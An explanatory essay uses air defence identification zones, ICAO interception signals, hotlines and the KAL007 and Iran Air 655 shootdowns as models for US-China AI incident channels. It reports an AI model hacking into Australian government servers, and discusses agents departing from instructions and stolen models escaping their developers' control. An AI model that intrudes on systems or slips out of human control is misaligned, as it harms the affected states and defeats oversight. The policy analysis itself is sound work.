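# Military crisis communication as a template for AI incidents: air defence zones, interception signals and hotlines

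## What crisis communication has to do

Crisis communication is how states and their armed forces find out what a rival's aircraft, ships or missiles are doing before they react. It relies on rules for identifying unknown craft, agreed signals, and direct lines between headquarters or leaders, the best known being the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Governments and technology companies now face a related problem with AI systems. In late September 2026 news broke that a model built by the American company OpenAI had hacked into Australian government servers, an episode that The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) cites in a plea for international guard rails. In the same week the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both events raise the question of whether,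 when an autonomous system does something alarming, its developer and the affected state can talk quickly and usefully enough to prevent a damaging reaction.

If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, security experts from both countries warned in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A crisis message therefore has to arrive quickly, but it also has to help the other government judge whether to treat the event as an attack, whether to expect more of the same, and whether the sender can stop it. A prompt message saying only that someone is looking into the problem does not help with any of these judgments.

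### Five steps

Any crisis exchange has to complete five steps. In an invented example, an unexpected aircraft is heading for a coast. It is 160 nautical miles out and flying at 480 knots, so the country's air defences have twenty minutes before it arrives.

1. Notice the event. A radar operator has to see the aircraft and realise that it does not belong to the day's scheduled traffic.
2. Establish whose it is. The aircraft's transponder, a device that answers radar with an identifying code, is silent. Controllers check flight plans, trace the track backwards and conclude that the aircraft took off from a neighbour's military airfield. The general term for this step is attribution.
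3. Reach someone who can answer. The crew does not respond by radio. The duty officer telephones the neighbour's air staff and spends eight minutes with people who know nothing about the flight before an officer with the day's orders comes on the line.
4. Be believed. That officer explains that the aircraft is a transport whose radio and transponder have failed. An attacker would tell the same story. But the officer also gives the aircraft's type and markings, and a fighter pilot who has meanwhile drawn alongside sees exactly that.
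5. Change what happens next. The air defence commander stands the missile crews down, and the fighter leads the transport to a runway.

Each step depends on the ones before it, and every step takes time. The aircraft covered 64 nautical miles while the duty officer was searching for the right person. If the missile crews had fired in the meantime, the call would have established the truth too late to be of any use.

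The last step can succeed if the sender recalls the machine or switches it off, or if the receiver changes its own response. With autonomous weapons, the sender sometimes can't intervene. One reason to give a drone autonomy is to let it keep operating without a radio link, and *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that its operators then have no means of calling it back. In that case, success depends entirely on whether the other side holds its fire.

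With AI systems, the trouble can begin at the first step. An air force knows roughly what an intruder looks like on radar. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which warning signs to watch for when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system ("loss of control"), and no common framework among governments for responding. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that developers prepare by announcing in advance how they will test their models for dangerous capabilities. That would help, but testing what a model can do before release does not show what a copy of it is later doing on someone else's network.

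### Three instruments

Militaries have three kinds of instrument for these steps. All three are confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices that reduce the chance of misreading a rival.

Identification rules apply before anything has gone wrong. In an air defence identification zone (ADIZ), which often reaches beyond national territory, a state asks aircraft to identify themselves. Such rules serve the first two steps, because they identify the aircraft that comply and make those that don't stand out. CNAS proposed in 2021 that militaries extend the idea to autonomous vehicles, by marking them with paint, lights or radio broadcasts that show their degree of autonomy, or by keeping them out of agreed areas. Software would need a digital counterpart, such as an identifier that it sends with its requests. CNAS also noted that the owner chooses whether to display a marking, so a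 rival will trust it only where the owner gains more from honesty than from deception.

Signals between the parties on the spot are the second instrument. In an interception, a military aircraft goes up to identify another aircraft and, if necessary, direct it, and the two pilots communicate by radio or by standard movements of their aircraft. This serves the third and fifth steps, and it can settle a doubt about the second because the interceptor's pilot can look at the other aircraft. Signalling takes seconds and doesn't need a headquarters, but it reaches only the person at the controls, who knows where the aircraft is going and may not know what the government behind it intends. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to receive the signals. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) therefore recommends standard signals for uncrewed aircraft and ships, and a way to indicate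 that their operators have lost control of them. The second proposal is harder, since equipment on board would have to detect the loss of control before it could signal it.

The third instrument is a line between headquarters or leaders. A hotline is a permanent, dedicated link between two governments or militaries for use in a crisis. A deconfliction line connects military staffs who operate in the same area and use it routinely to avoid accidents. These lines serve the third and fourth steps, and also the fifth when the people on them can give orders. Of the three instruments, only these lines can carry an explanation. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, hosted concluded that hotlines can help to clarify "who" or "what" was responsible for a military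 escalation.

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh argue in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the existing lines between Washington and Beijing lack people with the expertise to describe an AI incident and judge how serious it is. They want a dedicated channel that both sides use regularly for non-emergency exchanges, so that officials have some practice with it before an emergency.

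None of the three instruments is enough by itself to make the other side believe a message, but a combination can come close. A foreign navy can watch how an autonomous ship behaves even though it cannot inspect the ship's code, and CNAS counts this as a main advantage of written rules for such systems. If a hotline caller promises that the ship will turn back at an agreed boundary, the listener can find out within the hour whether it did.

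### AI agents, their developers and opacity

An AI model is a program that learned its abilities from large amounts of data. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code or using websites. If a person tells an agent to look for weaknesses in a company's network, the agent chooses the steps, possibly hundreds of them, and nobody has to approve each one. An AI developer is a company that builds and runs advanced AI models, such as OpenAI. The operator is whoever set the agent to work, and may be the developer or one of its customers.

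Opacity means that nobody, including the developer, can reliably determine why an AI system acted as it did. Engineers build a model by running a training process that adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can look up the reason for an action in those numbers. A developer that keeps good records can list the commands an agent ran and the sites it visited, but it cannot be sure why the agent chose them or whether it would choose them again in slightly different circumstances.

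An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or could have caused, serious harm that its operator did not intend. This definition includes near misses because they are useful for learning, but it is probably too broad for an emergency line. Elmgren and Koh limit their proposed channel to discrete events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines. The participants in the 2023 workshop could not agree on which model behaviours should count as incidents. Two governments that have not agreed on what an incident is will also disagree about when to use the line.

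### Who may need to talk

In the aircraft example, the officer who answered the telephone served in the same air force as the crew. An AI system usually belongs to a private company, which is why Shoker and colleagues concluded that many confidence-building measures would have to include more than governments. Four kinds of conversation may be necessary.

The first is between the developer and the victim, the organisation or person whose systems the agent entered or damaged. Either may notice the incident. The victim may see the damage without knowing whose agent caused it, while the developer has records of the agent's actions but has not yet read them.

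Developers also have to talk to states. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the American standards agency, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority that a particular event has occurred. The authority may be in the developer's own country or, as in the Australian case, in a foreign one.

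Governments need to talk urgently when one suspects that another is behind an agent's actions. A government can pass on only what it knows, so the quality of that conversation depends on the link between developer and state. Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic incident reporting remains underdeveloped in both China and the United States and that this could cause confusion. They would open a channel anyway, since waiting for mature reporting systems may take too long. It is also possible that neither government runs the system. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines China learning that an AI model from a company in a third country is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington could share information and coordinate a response, but someone would still have to contact the company.

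Finally, developers may need to talk to one another when one company's agent attacks another's systems or when a fault in one model is likely to exist in others. Shoker and colleagues thought this could start with informal meetings between companies that already know each other, and might later require a coordinating body like the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that industry representatives also join the talks between the two governments.

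An incident that crosses a border can require several of these conversations in a row. The victim tells its own government, which calls the developer's government, which calls the developer, and the answer comes back by the same route. All five steps apply to each conversation. Each handover also takes time, and an official without technical knowledge could garble the message.

### Two expectations

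One view is that governments can adapt a proven model to AI incidents. Ruhl draws on the 1963 agreement that created the hotline and a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union undertook to communicate about nuclear weapons accidents. The argument requires the situations to be alike, with two rivals, an event that neither wanted and little time, but software need not resemble warheads. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) quotes the hope that a direct link would avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings", all of which can also arise over an AI agent.

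Forces that act on their own initiative are not new either. Warships and privateers, the privately owned ships that states licensed to attack enemy trade, operated with great independence. According to CNAS, European states managed them through prize law, which set rules on which ships they could attack and how they should treat the crews. CNAS judged in 2024 that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the American and Soviet navies but did not end them. It adds that such measures do not restrain a state that escalates on purpose. The evidence for hotlines is thinner. Ruhl admits that most crisis calls remain classified and that nobody can rerun history without the hotline to see what it contributed.

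The rival view is that all this worked because a human at the other end knew the orders. An officer who says that a crew got lost can check the flight plan and mission order, and can soon question the pilot. The operator of an autonomous system may have none of these. CNAS asked whether, if such a system opened fire, the other side should take it as a deliberate signal from political leaders or as an accident. An essay from CISS, Tsinghua University's international security centre in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent, because autonomy and opacity make a malfunction harder to tell from an attack. A government might truthfully tell a worried caller "we do not know why it did that", but a government hiding an attack would say the same.

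Part of the older case for this view is out of date. In 2021 CNAS wrote that even the most advanced AI systems could not follow the kind of broad guidance commanders give troops. Today's agents take instructions in ordinary language. But the doubt about intent remains, because an agent can understand an instruction and still depart from it.

The two views disagree about the fourth and fifth steps. A government can still notice an event and telephone the developer of an opaque system, but opacity weakens the answer the developer can give. Those who trust the military precedent reasonably reply that a caller can be useful without explaining the machine. If the caller says "We did not order this and we are shutting it down", the listener can check the statement by seeing whether the system stops. But this works only while the developer can stop it. If the agent is running on computers beyond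 the developer's reach, or if thieves have copied the model, a case that Elmgren and Koh expressly want their channel to cover, the caller can neither explain the system's behaviour nor demonstrate control by shutting it down.

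## How air defence zones and interception signals work

### Where the zones came from

A coastal state's airspace normally ends 12 nautical miles out to sea. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers that distance in ninety seconds, so a state that waited until an unknown aircraft crossed the line would have almost no time to find out what it was. An ADIZ gives the state more time by asking aircraft to identify themselves further out.

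The United States set up the first air defence zone on 27 December 1950, six months into the Korean War and shortly after President Truman proclaimed a national emergency. The air force had put its units on alert because of the war and found that they coordinated badly. Under the new system, if controllers could not identify an aircraft by radio, the air force sent up fighters to look at it. About twenty countries and regions now run such zones. South Korea's dates from 1951 and Japan's from 1969, and the American military drew the original boundaries of both.

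No treaty defines an ADIZ. Each state draws its own, usually on the legal argument that a state may set reasonable conditions for entering its territory. Under that argument, no other state has to consent, which is probably one reason governments never negotiated a common rule. Another may be that a treaty would force them to settle their disagreement about how far a coastal state's authority extends over the open sea. International recognition of the zones is mostly procedural. The *Manual concerning Interception of Civil Aircraft* (1990), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, lists the creation of an ADIZ among the changes that states must announce to pilots in advance, but it sets no limit on a zone's size.

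A state can refuse an aircraft entry to its own airspace or order an aircraft inside it to land. It has no such general power in the part of an ADIZ that lies over the high seas, where aircraft of all nations may fly. International law applies there, and the foreword to ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024), Annex 2 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, states that its rules bind aircraft over the high seas without exception. The coastal state has only indirect leverage. It can turn away an aircraft that wants to land but has not identified itself, and it can send a fighter to observe an aircraft in the zone.

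The United States' stated policy is not to apply the procedures of its air defence identification zones (ADIZs) to foreign aircraft that do not intend to enter its airspace. Likewise, its military aircraft do not identify themselves when crossing a foreign ADIZ if they do not intend to enter that country's airspace, unless the United States has agreed to do so.

### Two authorities over the same sea

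On 23 November 2013, China announced an air defence zone over the East China Sea that took effect the same morning. The zone covered the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and a submerged rock on which South Korea has built structures. About half of it overlapped Japan's zone. China required every aircraft, civil or military and whatever its destination, to report a flight plan, answer radio enquiries, keep any transponder switched on and display its markings. China threatened "emergency defensive measures" against aircraft that refused to follow instructions.

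Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, declared that the rules had no validity for Japan. The United States flew two B-52 bombers through the zone three days after the announcement. South Korea extended its own zone in December, so that it overlapped with both neighbours'. A Chinese spokesman responded to criticism by saying that different countries have set different rules. This was true, and South Korea also asks for flight plans from aircraft that are only passing through. Chuck Hagel, then the American defence secretary, conceded that ADIZs were not new but objected to the lack of consultation. But states have generally declared their zones unilaterally. China's threat of force against aircraft over the high seas, and over islands whose ownership was in dispute, was harder to defend than the lack of consultation.

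Air defence zones can overlap without causing a crisis. When Japan moved the edge of its zone 22 kilometres into Taiwan's in 2010, Taipei expressed "extreme regret", but the two sides reached an understanding on how to handle the overlap.

Airlines also found a way to comply in the Chinese dispute. The State Department said that it expected American carriers to follow the notices that foreign governments issue to pilots, but that this did not mean accepting China's requirements. The carriers then filed flight plans with both China and Japan. Identification can therefore work where authority is disputed, as long as identifying oneself concedes nothing. Military aircraft do not have this option, because their governments treat compliance as a concession. Their silence may mean only that they reject the zone, so it no longer helps a radar operator tell a threat from a routine patrol. Any identification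 scheme, including one for AI agents, depends on honest participants identifying themselves.

### From flight plan to interception

In the United States, pilots must file a flight plan for most flights into an air defence identification zone (ADIZ) and depart within five minutes of the planned time, according to *Section 6. National Security and Interception Procedures* of the Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots. Air defence staff can then estimate when and where the aircraft should appear.

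In the zone around the mainland, the pilot must also switch on a transponder that reports altitude and answers with a code assigned to that flight. The pilot cannot use the general-purpose code 1200, because many aircraft can use it at once. The crew stays in two-way radio contact and reports its position on the way in. A pilot flying under visual flight rules on a route with no reporting point must call at least fifteen minutes before entering the zone and give the expected time, place and altitude of entry.

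Next, air defence staff compare the radar track with the plan. FAA's *Security Control of Air Traffic* (1972) describes how NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, classed aircraft as friendly, unknown or hostile by time and distance tolerances. An aircraft had to arrive within five minutes of its estimated time and stay within 10 nautical miles of its planned route in a domestic zone, or 20 in a coastal one. FAA's *Section 6. National Security and Interception Procedures* (2015) still gave five minutes, 10 miles over land and 20 over water, though the current edition omits the distances. Bob Tait's Australian guide for pilots gives the same figures and adds that pilots must report any expected delay of more than two minutes, well before the delay becomes a reason for interception.

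These tolerances are generous. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers 40 nautical miles in five minutes, so over water it could be anywhere in a rectangle 80 nautical miles long and 40 wide and still count as following its flight plan. Tighter limits would expose more intruders, but they would also lead to fighters intercepting airliners delayed by headwinds. The FAA pointed out in 1972 that unnecessary interceptions were expensive and could unsettle the people on board.

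Another way to reduce false alarms is to ignore aircraft that seem too slow to be dangerous. In 1959 NORAD stopped requiring identification of aircraft flying in a domestic zone at 150 knots or less and no higher than 3,000 feet, or 4,000 in Alaska. An intruder who learns of such an exemption can avoid identification by staying within its limits.

If a track does not match any flight plan, the first step is a telephone call within the same country. ICAO wants air defence units to make every effort to identify an aircraft through civil air traffic control, and to intercept it only as a last resort. Its manual notes that one unit may class an aircraft as "strayed" while another classes it as "unidentified". This can happen when the civil controller knows which flight has left its route but the military operator sees only an unexplained track. The danger is that the controller's information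 reaches the operator late or not at all because the line between their offices is slow or broken.

If the call does not identify the aircraft, fighters take off. NORAD's 1959 rules required squadrons near a zone to keep two aircraft on five-minute alert, so an airliner could fly another 40 miles before the fighters were airborne.

Under ICAO's recommended method, the leading fighter approaches from behind and takes up a position slightly above, ahead and to the left of the other aircraft, where its pilot can see the fighter. The fighter stays at least 300 metres away at first, then closes in gently, only as far as needed to read the aircraft's markings, and breaks away in a shallow dive. ICAO warns that an airline crew may take several minutes to notice a fighter, even in daylight and good weather, because the view from a cockpit is narrow.

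Automatic equipment can also cause misunderstandings. Many airliners carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend to avoid a collision. If the system treats the fighter as a collision risk, the crew may climb or descend before they know a fighter is intercepting them, and the fighter pilot may mistake the manoeuvre for evasion. ICAO's remedy is for the fighter to stop transmitting its altitude at least 20 nautical miles from the airliner, which prevents the system from ordering the manoeuvre.

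After identifying the aircraft, the fighter pilot usually releases it. If the aircraft is off course or heading for a prohibited area, the fighter can lead it away or direct it to an airfield. The FAA also describes a more forceful step for a pilot who does not respond. The fighter crosses the aircraft's path with at least 500 feet of separation, rocking its wings, and turns in the direction the other pilot should take. It can repeat the crossing while releasing flares. The FAA warns that a pilot who still does not comply may face the use of force.

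### The signals

ICAO prescribes six visual signals for interceptions, three for the intercepting aircraft and three for the intercepted one, and a reply to each. The table pairs them with the closest of the spoken phrases that ICAO prescribes for crews who make radio contact but lack a common language.

| Sender | Visual signal | Nearest spoken phrase | Meaning | Required reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
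| Interceptor | Rocks its wings and flashes its navigation lights irregularly, from slightly above, ahead and normally to the left; after the reply, makes a slow level turn | FOLLOW | You have been intercepted. Follow me. | Rock wings, flash navigation lights irregularly, and follow |
| Interceptor | Breaks away abruptly in a climbing turn of 90 degrees or more, without crossing the other aircraft's path | PROCEED | You may proceed. | Rock wings |
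| Interceptor | Lowers its landing gear, shows steady landing lights and flies over the runway | YOU LAND | Land at this aerodrome. | Lower landing gear, show steady landing lights, follow, and land if it seems safe |
| Intercepted aircraft | Raises its landing gear and flashes its landing lights while passing 300 to 600 metres above the runway, then keeps circling | LAND, with the name of another place | The aerodrome is inadequate. | Raise landing gear and signal "follow me", or give the breakaway signal |
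| Intercepted aircraft | Switches all its lights on and off at regular intervals | CAN NOT | Cannot comply. | Give the breakaway signal |
| Intercepted aircraft | Flashes all its lights irregularly | MAYDAY | In distress. | Give the breakaway signal |

The interceptor's other phrases are CALL SIGN, which asks for the aircraft's name, and DESCEND. The intercepted crew can also give its own call sign, acknowledge an instruction (WILCO, "will comply"), ask for a repeat (REPEAT), request a descent (DESCEND), or report that it is lost (AM LOST) or has been hijacked (HIJACK). Both sides transmit each phrase twice.

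Radio and transponder carry the rest of the exchange:

| Channel or code | Use |
|---|---|
| 121.5 MHz | The international emergency frequency. An intercepted crew calls on it at once, giving its identity and the nature of the flight. |
| Transponder code 7500 | Hijacking |
| Transponder code 7600 | Radio failure |
| Transponder code 7700 | Emergency. An intercepted aircraft also selects this code, unless air traffic control instructs otherwise. |

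If someone else radios the crew an instruction that conflicts with the fighter's, ICAO rules require the crew to ask for clarification while continuing to follow the fighter's instructions.

### Why a small vocabulary works between strangers

The intercepting and intercepted pilots may have no common language and may come from countries hostile to each other, but they can communicate because both have learned the same short list of ICAO signals. National authorities copy these signals into their own rules. Hong Kong AIS's *ENR 1.12 Interception of Civil Aircraft* (2025), a notice from the territory's aeronautical information service, requires the ICAO signals and responses, and UK CAA's *SERA.11015 Interception* sets out the same signals. ICAO also requires aircraft on international flights to carry the signals in writing, so a pilot who has forgotten them can look them up.

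The list of signals can be short because an interception has few possible outcomes. The aircraft can follow, land or go on its way, and if it does none of these, the interceptor mainly needs to know whether the crew is unable to comply or in distress. With so few meanings to convey, the signals can be very different from one another. Pilots normally say UNABLE and SAY AGAIN on the radio, but in an interception ICAO has them say CAN NOT and REPEAT, which a person with little English is more likely to understand.

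The required replies matter as much as the signals. If a fighter pilot rocks the wings and the airliner rocks its own in reply, the fighter pilot knows that the crew has noticed and understood. The airliner's turn afterwards is even better evidence, and neither pilot has to trust the other's account.

The small vocabulary covers what an aircraft should do next but has very few signals to explain why it is there. A crew can report that it is lost or hijacked, but it has no signal for a wrongly set navigation system, and a crew that does not know it is off course will not report being lost. With these signals, an intercepting pilot can detect a lie only from how the other aircraft moves, and an uncrewed aircraft may not answer at all. The Chicago Convention itself covers only civil aircraft, so a fighter pilot who draws alongside a foreign bomber cannot rely on it to guarantee an answer.

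A missing reply is therefore difficult to interpret. ICAO states that failure to comply does not necessarily indicate unfriendly intentions, and lists innocent explanations: an emergency, a hijacking, too little fuel to reach the airfield, confusion about the reason for the interception, misread signals, misunderstood radio messages and, rarely, a crew short of oxygen. If repeated attempts fail, ICAO advises the fighter to keep watching the aircraft until it lands or leaves the restricted area, and to report the matter afterwards. To follow this advice, an air defence commander must tolerate uncertainty while a silent aircraft flies on. Commanders have not always done so, as the shooting down of several airliners shows.

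### Why most alarms are false

Arithmetic also supports ICAO's caution. Suppose radar operators see 10,000 tracks, of which 5 are hostile, and a check flags 99% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 5 hostile tracks and 100 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and few real checks are likely to be so accurate.

On average the check flags 4.95 hostile tracks and 99.95 harmless ones, so the chance that any one alarm is right is 4.95 ÷ 104.9, or about 5%. The check is accurate, but harmless aircraft outnumber hostile ones by so much that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real detections.

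A second check of the same quality makes identification much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first check's. It flags 99% of the 4.95 hostile tracks again, leaving 4.90, but only 1% of the 99.95 harmless ones, leaving about 1. An aircraft that both checks flag has about an 83% probability of being hostile.

Working in odds gives the same result. Before any check, the odds that a track is hostile are 5 to 9,995, or 1 to 1,999. Each alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99. After one alarm, the odds are 99 to 1,999, roughly 1 to 20. After two, they are 9,801 to 1,999, nearly 5 to 1.

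| Tracks remaining | Hostile | Harmless | Chance that a given track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
| Flagged by one check | 4.95 | 99.95 | about 5% |
| Flagged by two independent checks | 4.90 | 1.0 | about 83% |
| Flagged by two checks that share a tenth of the first check's false alarms | 4.90 | 10.9 | about 31% |
| Flagged by two checks that always err together | 4.95 | 99.95 | about 5% |

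Requiring two alarms means that the defenders miss about 2% of hostile aircraft instead of 1%. Overestimating the independence of the checks is a greater danger. If whatever causes a false alarm in the first check also misleads the second just one time in ten, the probability that an aircraft is hostile after both alarms falls from 83% to 31%. If the two checks always make the same mistakes, the second alarm adds no information, although it may make the operators much more confident.

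Shared errors are easy to find in air defence. An electrical fault can disable both an aircraft's radio and its transponder. If the message containing a flight plan and its assigned code never reaches the air defence centre, the track will match no plan and operators will not recognise its code, giving them two grounds for suspicion with the same clerical cause. A fighter pilot's view of the aircraft is worth more than a third electronic check because it depends on paint and daylight. It is not wholly independent, however, if the controller has already told the pilot to expect an enemy. It also identifies the aircraft without establishing what its crew intends to do.

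In peacetime, hostile aircraft are far rarer than 5 in 10,000. Japan's defence ministry counted 704 scrambles in the year to March 2025, 464 in response to Chinese aircraft and 237 to Russian ones. NATO reported that its members' air forces scrambled more than 300 times in 2023 to intercept Russian military aircraft. None of these flights led to an exchange of fire. Many of the aircraft were military and may well have been sent to test or annoy the defenders, but they were not attacking. If only one track in a million is hostile, two independent alarms of the quality assumed above would still be right only about 1% of the time, which is enough to justify sending a fighter to look but far too low to justify firing.

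Tension leads commanders to assume that more tracks are hostile, which makes them trust an alarm more. A commander who believes, the day after an attack, that one track in ten is hostile would put the chance that a single alarm is right at about 92%. The radar and the check would be the same as before, and the one-in-ten estimate might be wrong.

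## Airliners misread as threats: four cases

In all four cases, the commanders had recent reason to expect trouble. An American reconnaissance aircraft was flying near Kamchatka on the night in 1983 when a Korean airliner strayed over the peninsula. The American cruiser that fired on an Iranian airliner in 1988 was in the middle of a gun battle. Iran had launched missiles at American forces four hours before one of its batteries shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. On 11 September 2001, hijackers had just destroyed four airliners when another Korean flight transmitted the code for a hijacking. The 2001 Korean flight landed safely, but all 735 people aboard the other three misread airliners died.

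| Flight | What the defenders took it for | Time available | Messages tried | What failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007 (1983) | An American reconnaissance aircraft | 26 minutes, from its approach to Sakhalin to the missile strike | Flashing lights and a burst of cannon fire; no radio call | Soviet forces never reached the crew |
| Iran Air 655 (1988) | An Iranian F-14 fighter | About 7 minutes in the air | At least ten radio warnings, seven of them on a frequency the airliner could not receive | The crew had no clear way to tell that the warnings were for them |
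| Ukraine International 752 (2020) | A cruise missile | 43 seconds, from classification as a threat to launch | One message to the operator's own command, which did not arrive | The operator reached nobody and fired |
| Korean Air 85 (2001) | A hijacked airliner | About 90 minutes, from hijack code to landing | Radio instructions to turn and divert; fighters in pursuit | The pilot turned as instructed, and the commander believed the turn |

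### Korean Air Lines 007: signals the crew never saw

Korean Air Lines 007, a Boeing 747 bound for Seoul, left Anchorage at 13:00 UTC on 31 August 1983. Its autopilot held a single magnetic heading almost all the way. The crew had either left it in heading mode or switched it to the navigation computers when the aircraft was already too far from its route for the autopilot to join it. ICAO investigated a second time after Russia handed over the flight recorders in January 1993. Its *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* records no evidence that the crew noticed the error in more than five hours.

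Soviet air defences confused the airliner with an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft flying north-east of Kamchatka. Their fighters tried and failed to intercept the airliner over the peninsula between 16:40 and 17:08. When it approached Sakhalin Island at about 18:00, the command posts there assumed it was the RC-135.

At 18:18 Gennadi Osipovich, the pilot of one fighter, reported that the target's navigation lights and flashing beacon were on. The Soviet government later said that the airliner had flown without lights. Ground control told Osipovich to flash his own lights and force the aircraft to land, and then to fire a warning burst from his cannon. By 18:21 he had reported flashing his lights and firing the burst. The airliner's cockpit voice recorder contains no reaction to either. ICAO could not establish where the fighter was at that moment, and an airline crew cannot see an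 aircraft behind them. Osipovich later said that his shells had no tracer, which would have made them very hard to see at night.

Shortly after 18:20 the airliner began to climb 2,000 feet, a routine change its crew had arranged with Tokyo. The fighter overshot, and the Soviet command took the climb for evasion. At 18:22 it repeated the order to destroy the target, and a missile struck at 18:26:02.

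The Soviet command posts were rushing to shoot the aircraft down before it left Soviet airspace, a deadline that had little to do with danger. In their hurry they made no exhaustive effort to identify it, although some doubt remained. Osipovich told ICAO that he had no idea it was a passenger aircraft, since Soviet pilots did not study foreign civil types. In a 1996 interview he said that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a civil aircraft, but had not told ground control because nobody asked. If the 1996 account is true, the command posts could have learned the most important fact about the target before the shooting by asking the pilot.

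Nobody called the airliner on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. Its radios worked; the crew spoke to Tokyo at about 18:15 and again a minute after the missile struck. A Japanese military radar was receiving its transponder code, although Japan said the operators did not know it was a civil aircraft off course. A Soviet pilot could see the airliner's lights, but no communication line connected him, the Japanese radar station and the radio operators in Tokyo.

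### The repairs after 1983

In July 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Tokyo that linked their air traffic control centres at Anchorage, Tokyo and Khabarovsk, with a direct voice circuit between Tokyo and Khabarovsk. If a civil aircraft strays, controllers at the three centres can ask one another to identify it, and whichever centre has radio contact can pass instructions to the crew.

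On the night of the shootdown, controllers would have had 106 minutes to use such a circuit, counting from the first attempted interception over Kamchatka. A single call might not have been enough. The crew believed they were on their planned route and reported their positions accordingly, so Tokyo could have replied in good faith that it had no airliner near Sakhalin. Khabarovsk would then have needed to propose a test, such as having Tokyo ask each airliner in the region to turn briefly while Soviet radar operators watched whether the unknown aircraft turned too. Someone would also have had to pass the result to the air defence command, because civil controllers did not give the order to fire.

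The other main reform was Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which ICAO's member states adopted in May 1984, though it took until October 1998 for enough of them to ratify it. The article requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight" and, in an interception, not to endanger the people on board. States may still order an intruding civil aircraft to land, and the aircraft must obey. The article also preserves states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence, and lawyers disagree about whether that permits a state to shoot down an airliner that hijackers are using as a weapon.

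Article 3 bis governs the decision to fire at an aircraft that the commander knows, or ought to know, is civil. It gives much less protection when the commander sincerely believes the target is a warplane or a missile, as the people who fired in 1988 and 2020 apparently did. In such cases it helps mainly by giving states more reason to check first, since they will have to answer for a mistake.

ICAO also published its first interception manual in 1984 and amended its interception rules, effective November 1986. President Reagan promised civil aviation free use of GPS, which would make it harder for airliners to stray off course. These measures did not help an airliner that was on its correct route in 1988.

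### Iran Air 655: warnings to a fighter that was not there

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with 290 people on board. Iran's military also used the airfield, and the Airbus was late, which made it harder to match with the timetable.

The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, received a report that an Iranian F-14 had taken off and was heading for his ship. The report was wrong partly because an operator had picked up a military transponder code, probably from an aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and associated it with the airliner. Meanwhile, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship's forward gun jammed, and Rogers ordered a turn to bring the rear gun to bear, so sharp that loose objects flew about the bridge and the combat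 information centre. The frigate *Sides* had detected the take-off itself but was told by radio link that the aircraft was an F-14, so both ships' identification came from the same source.

According to Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*, the *Vincennes* sent seven challenges on the military distress frequency, 243 MHz, addressed to an "Iranian aircraft", "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", and three more on 121.5 MHz. UPI (1988) reported that ICAO's investigators found the airliner had no equipment to receive 243 MHz. They counted four warnings on 121.5 MHz; the extra one probably came from the *Sides*, whose captain had also ordered radio warnings.

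That leaves three or four calls that the crew could have heard during a flight of about seven minutes, while they were also talking to air traffic controllers. These calls described an unidentified aircraft by its course, speed and position. But a ship's radar measures speed over the ground, while a pilot's airspeed indicator normally shows a lower figure during a climb. The crew knew they were flying an airliner on an established route, and could reasonably have thought that the Americans were warning someone else. Addressing the airliner by its civil transponder code would have been much better. A call to "the aircraft transmitting code 6760" would have singled it out, and the cruiser had received that code.

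Meanwhile, operators on the *Vincennes* reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as an attacker would, but it was actually climbing. The cruiser launched its missiles at 10:24:22.

The official American review, extracts of which appear in US Deadly Events' *1988 — July 3, USS Vincennes missile cruiser shoots down Iran Air 655*, placed the main responsibility on Iran. It argued that Iran had started the surface battle and then let an airliner fly into it, and that the airliner's crew had been negligent in not monitoring the distress frequency. The criticism of Iran for not holding the flight on the ground has some force. The criticism of the crew is weaker, because its main evidence is that they did not reply. UPI notes that they knew of the airline's instruction to monitor the distress frequency, 121.5 MHz, at all times, and they would also have stayed silent if they had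 heard the calls but not realised that the calls were meant for them.

### Ukraine International 752: forty-three seconds

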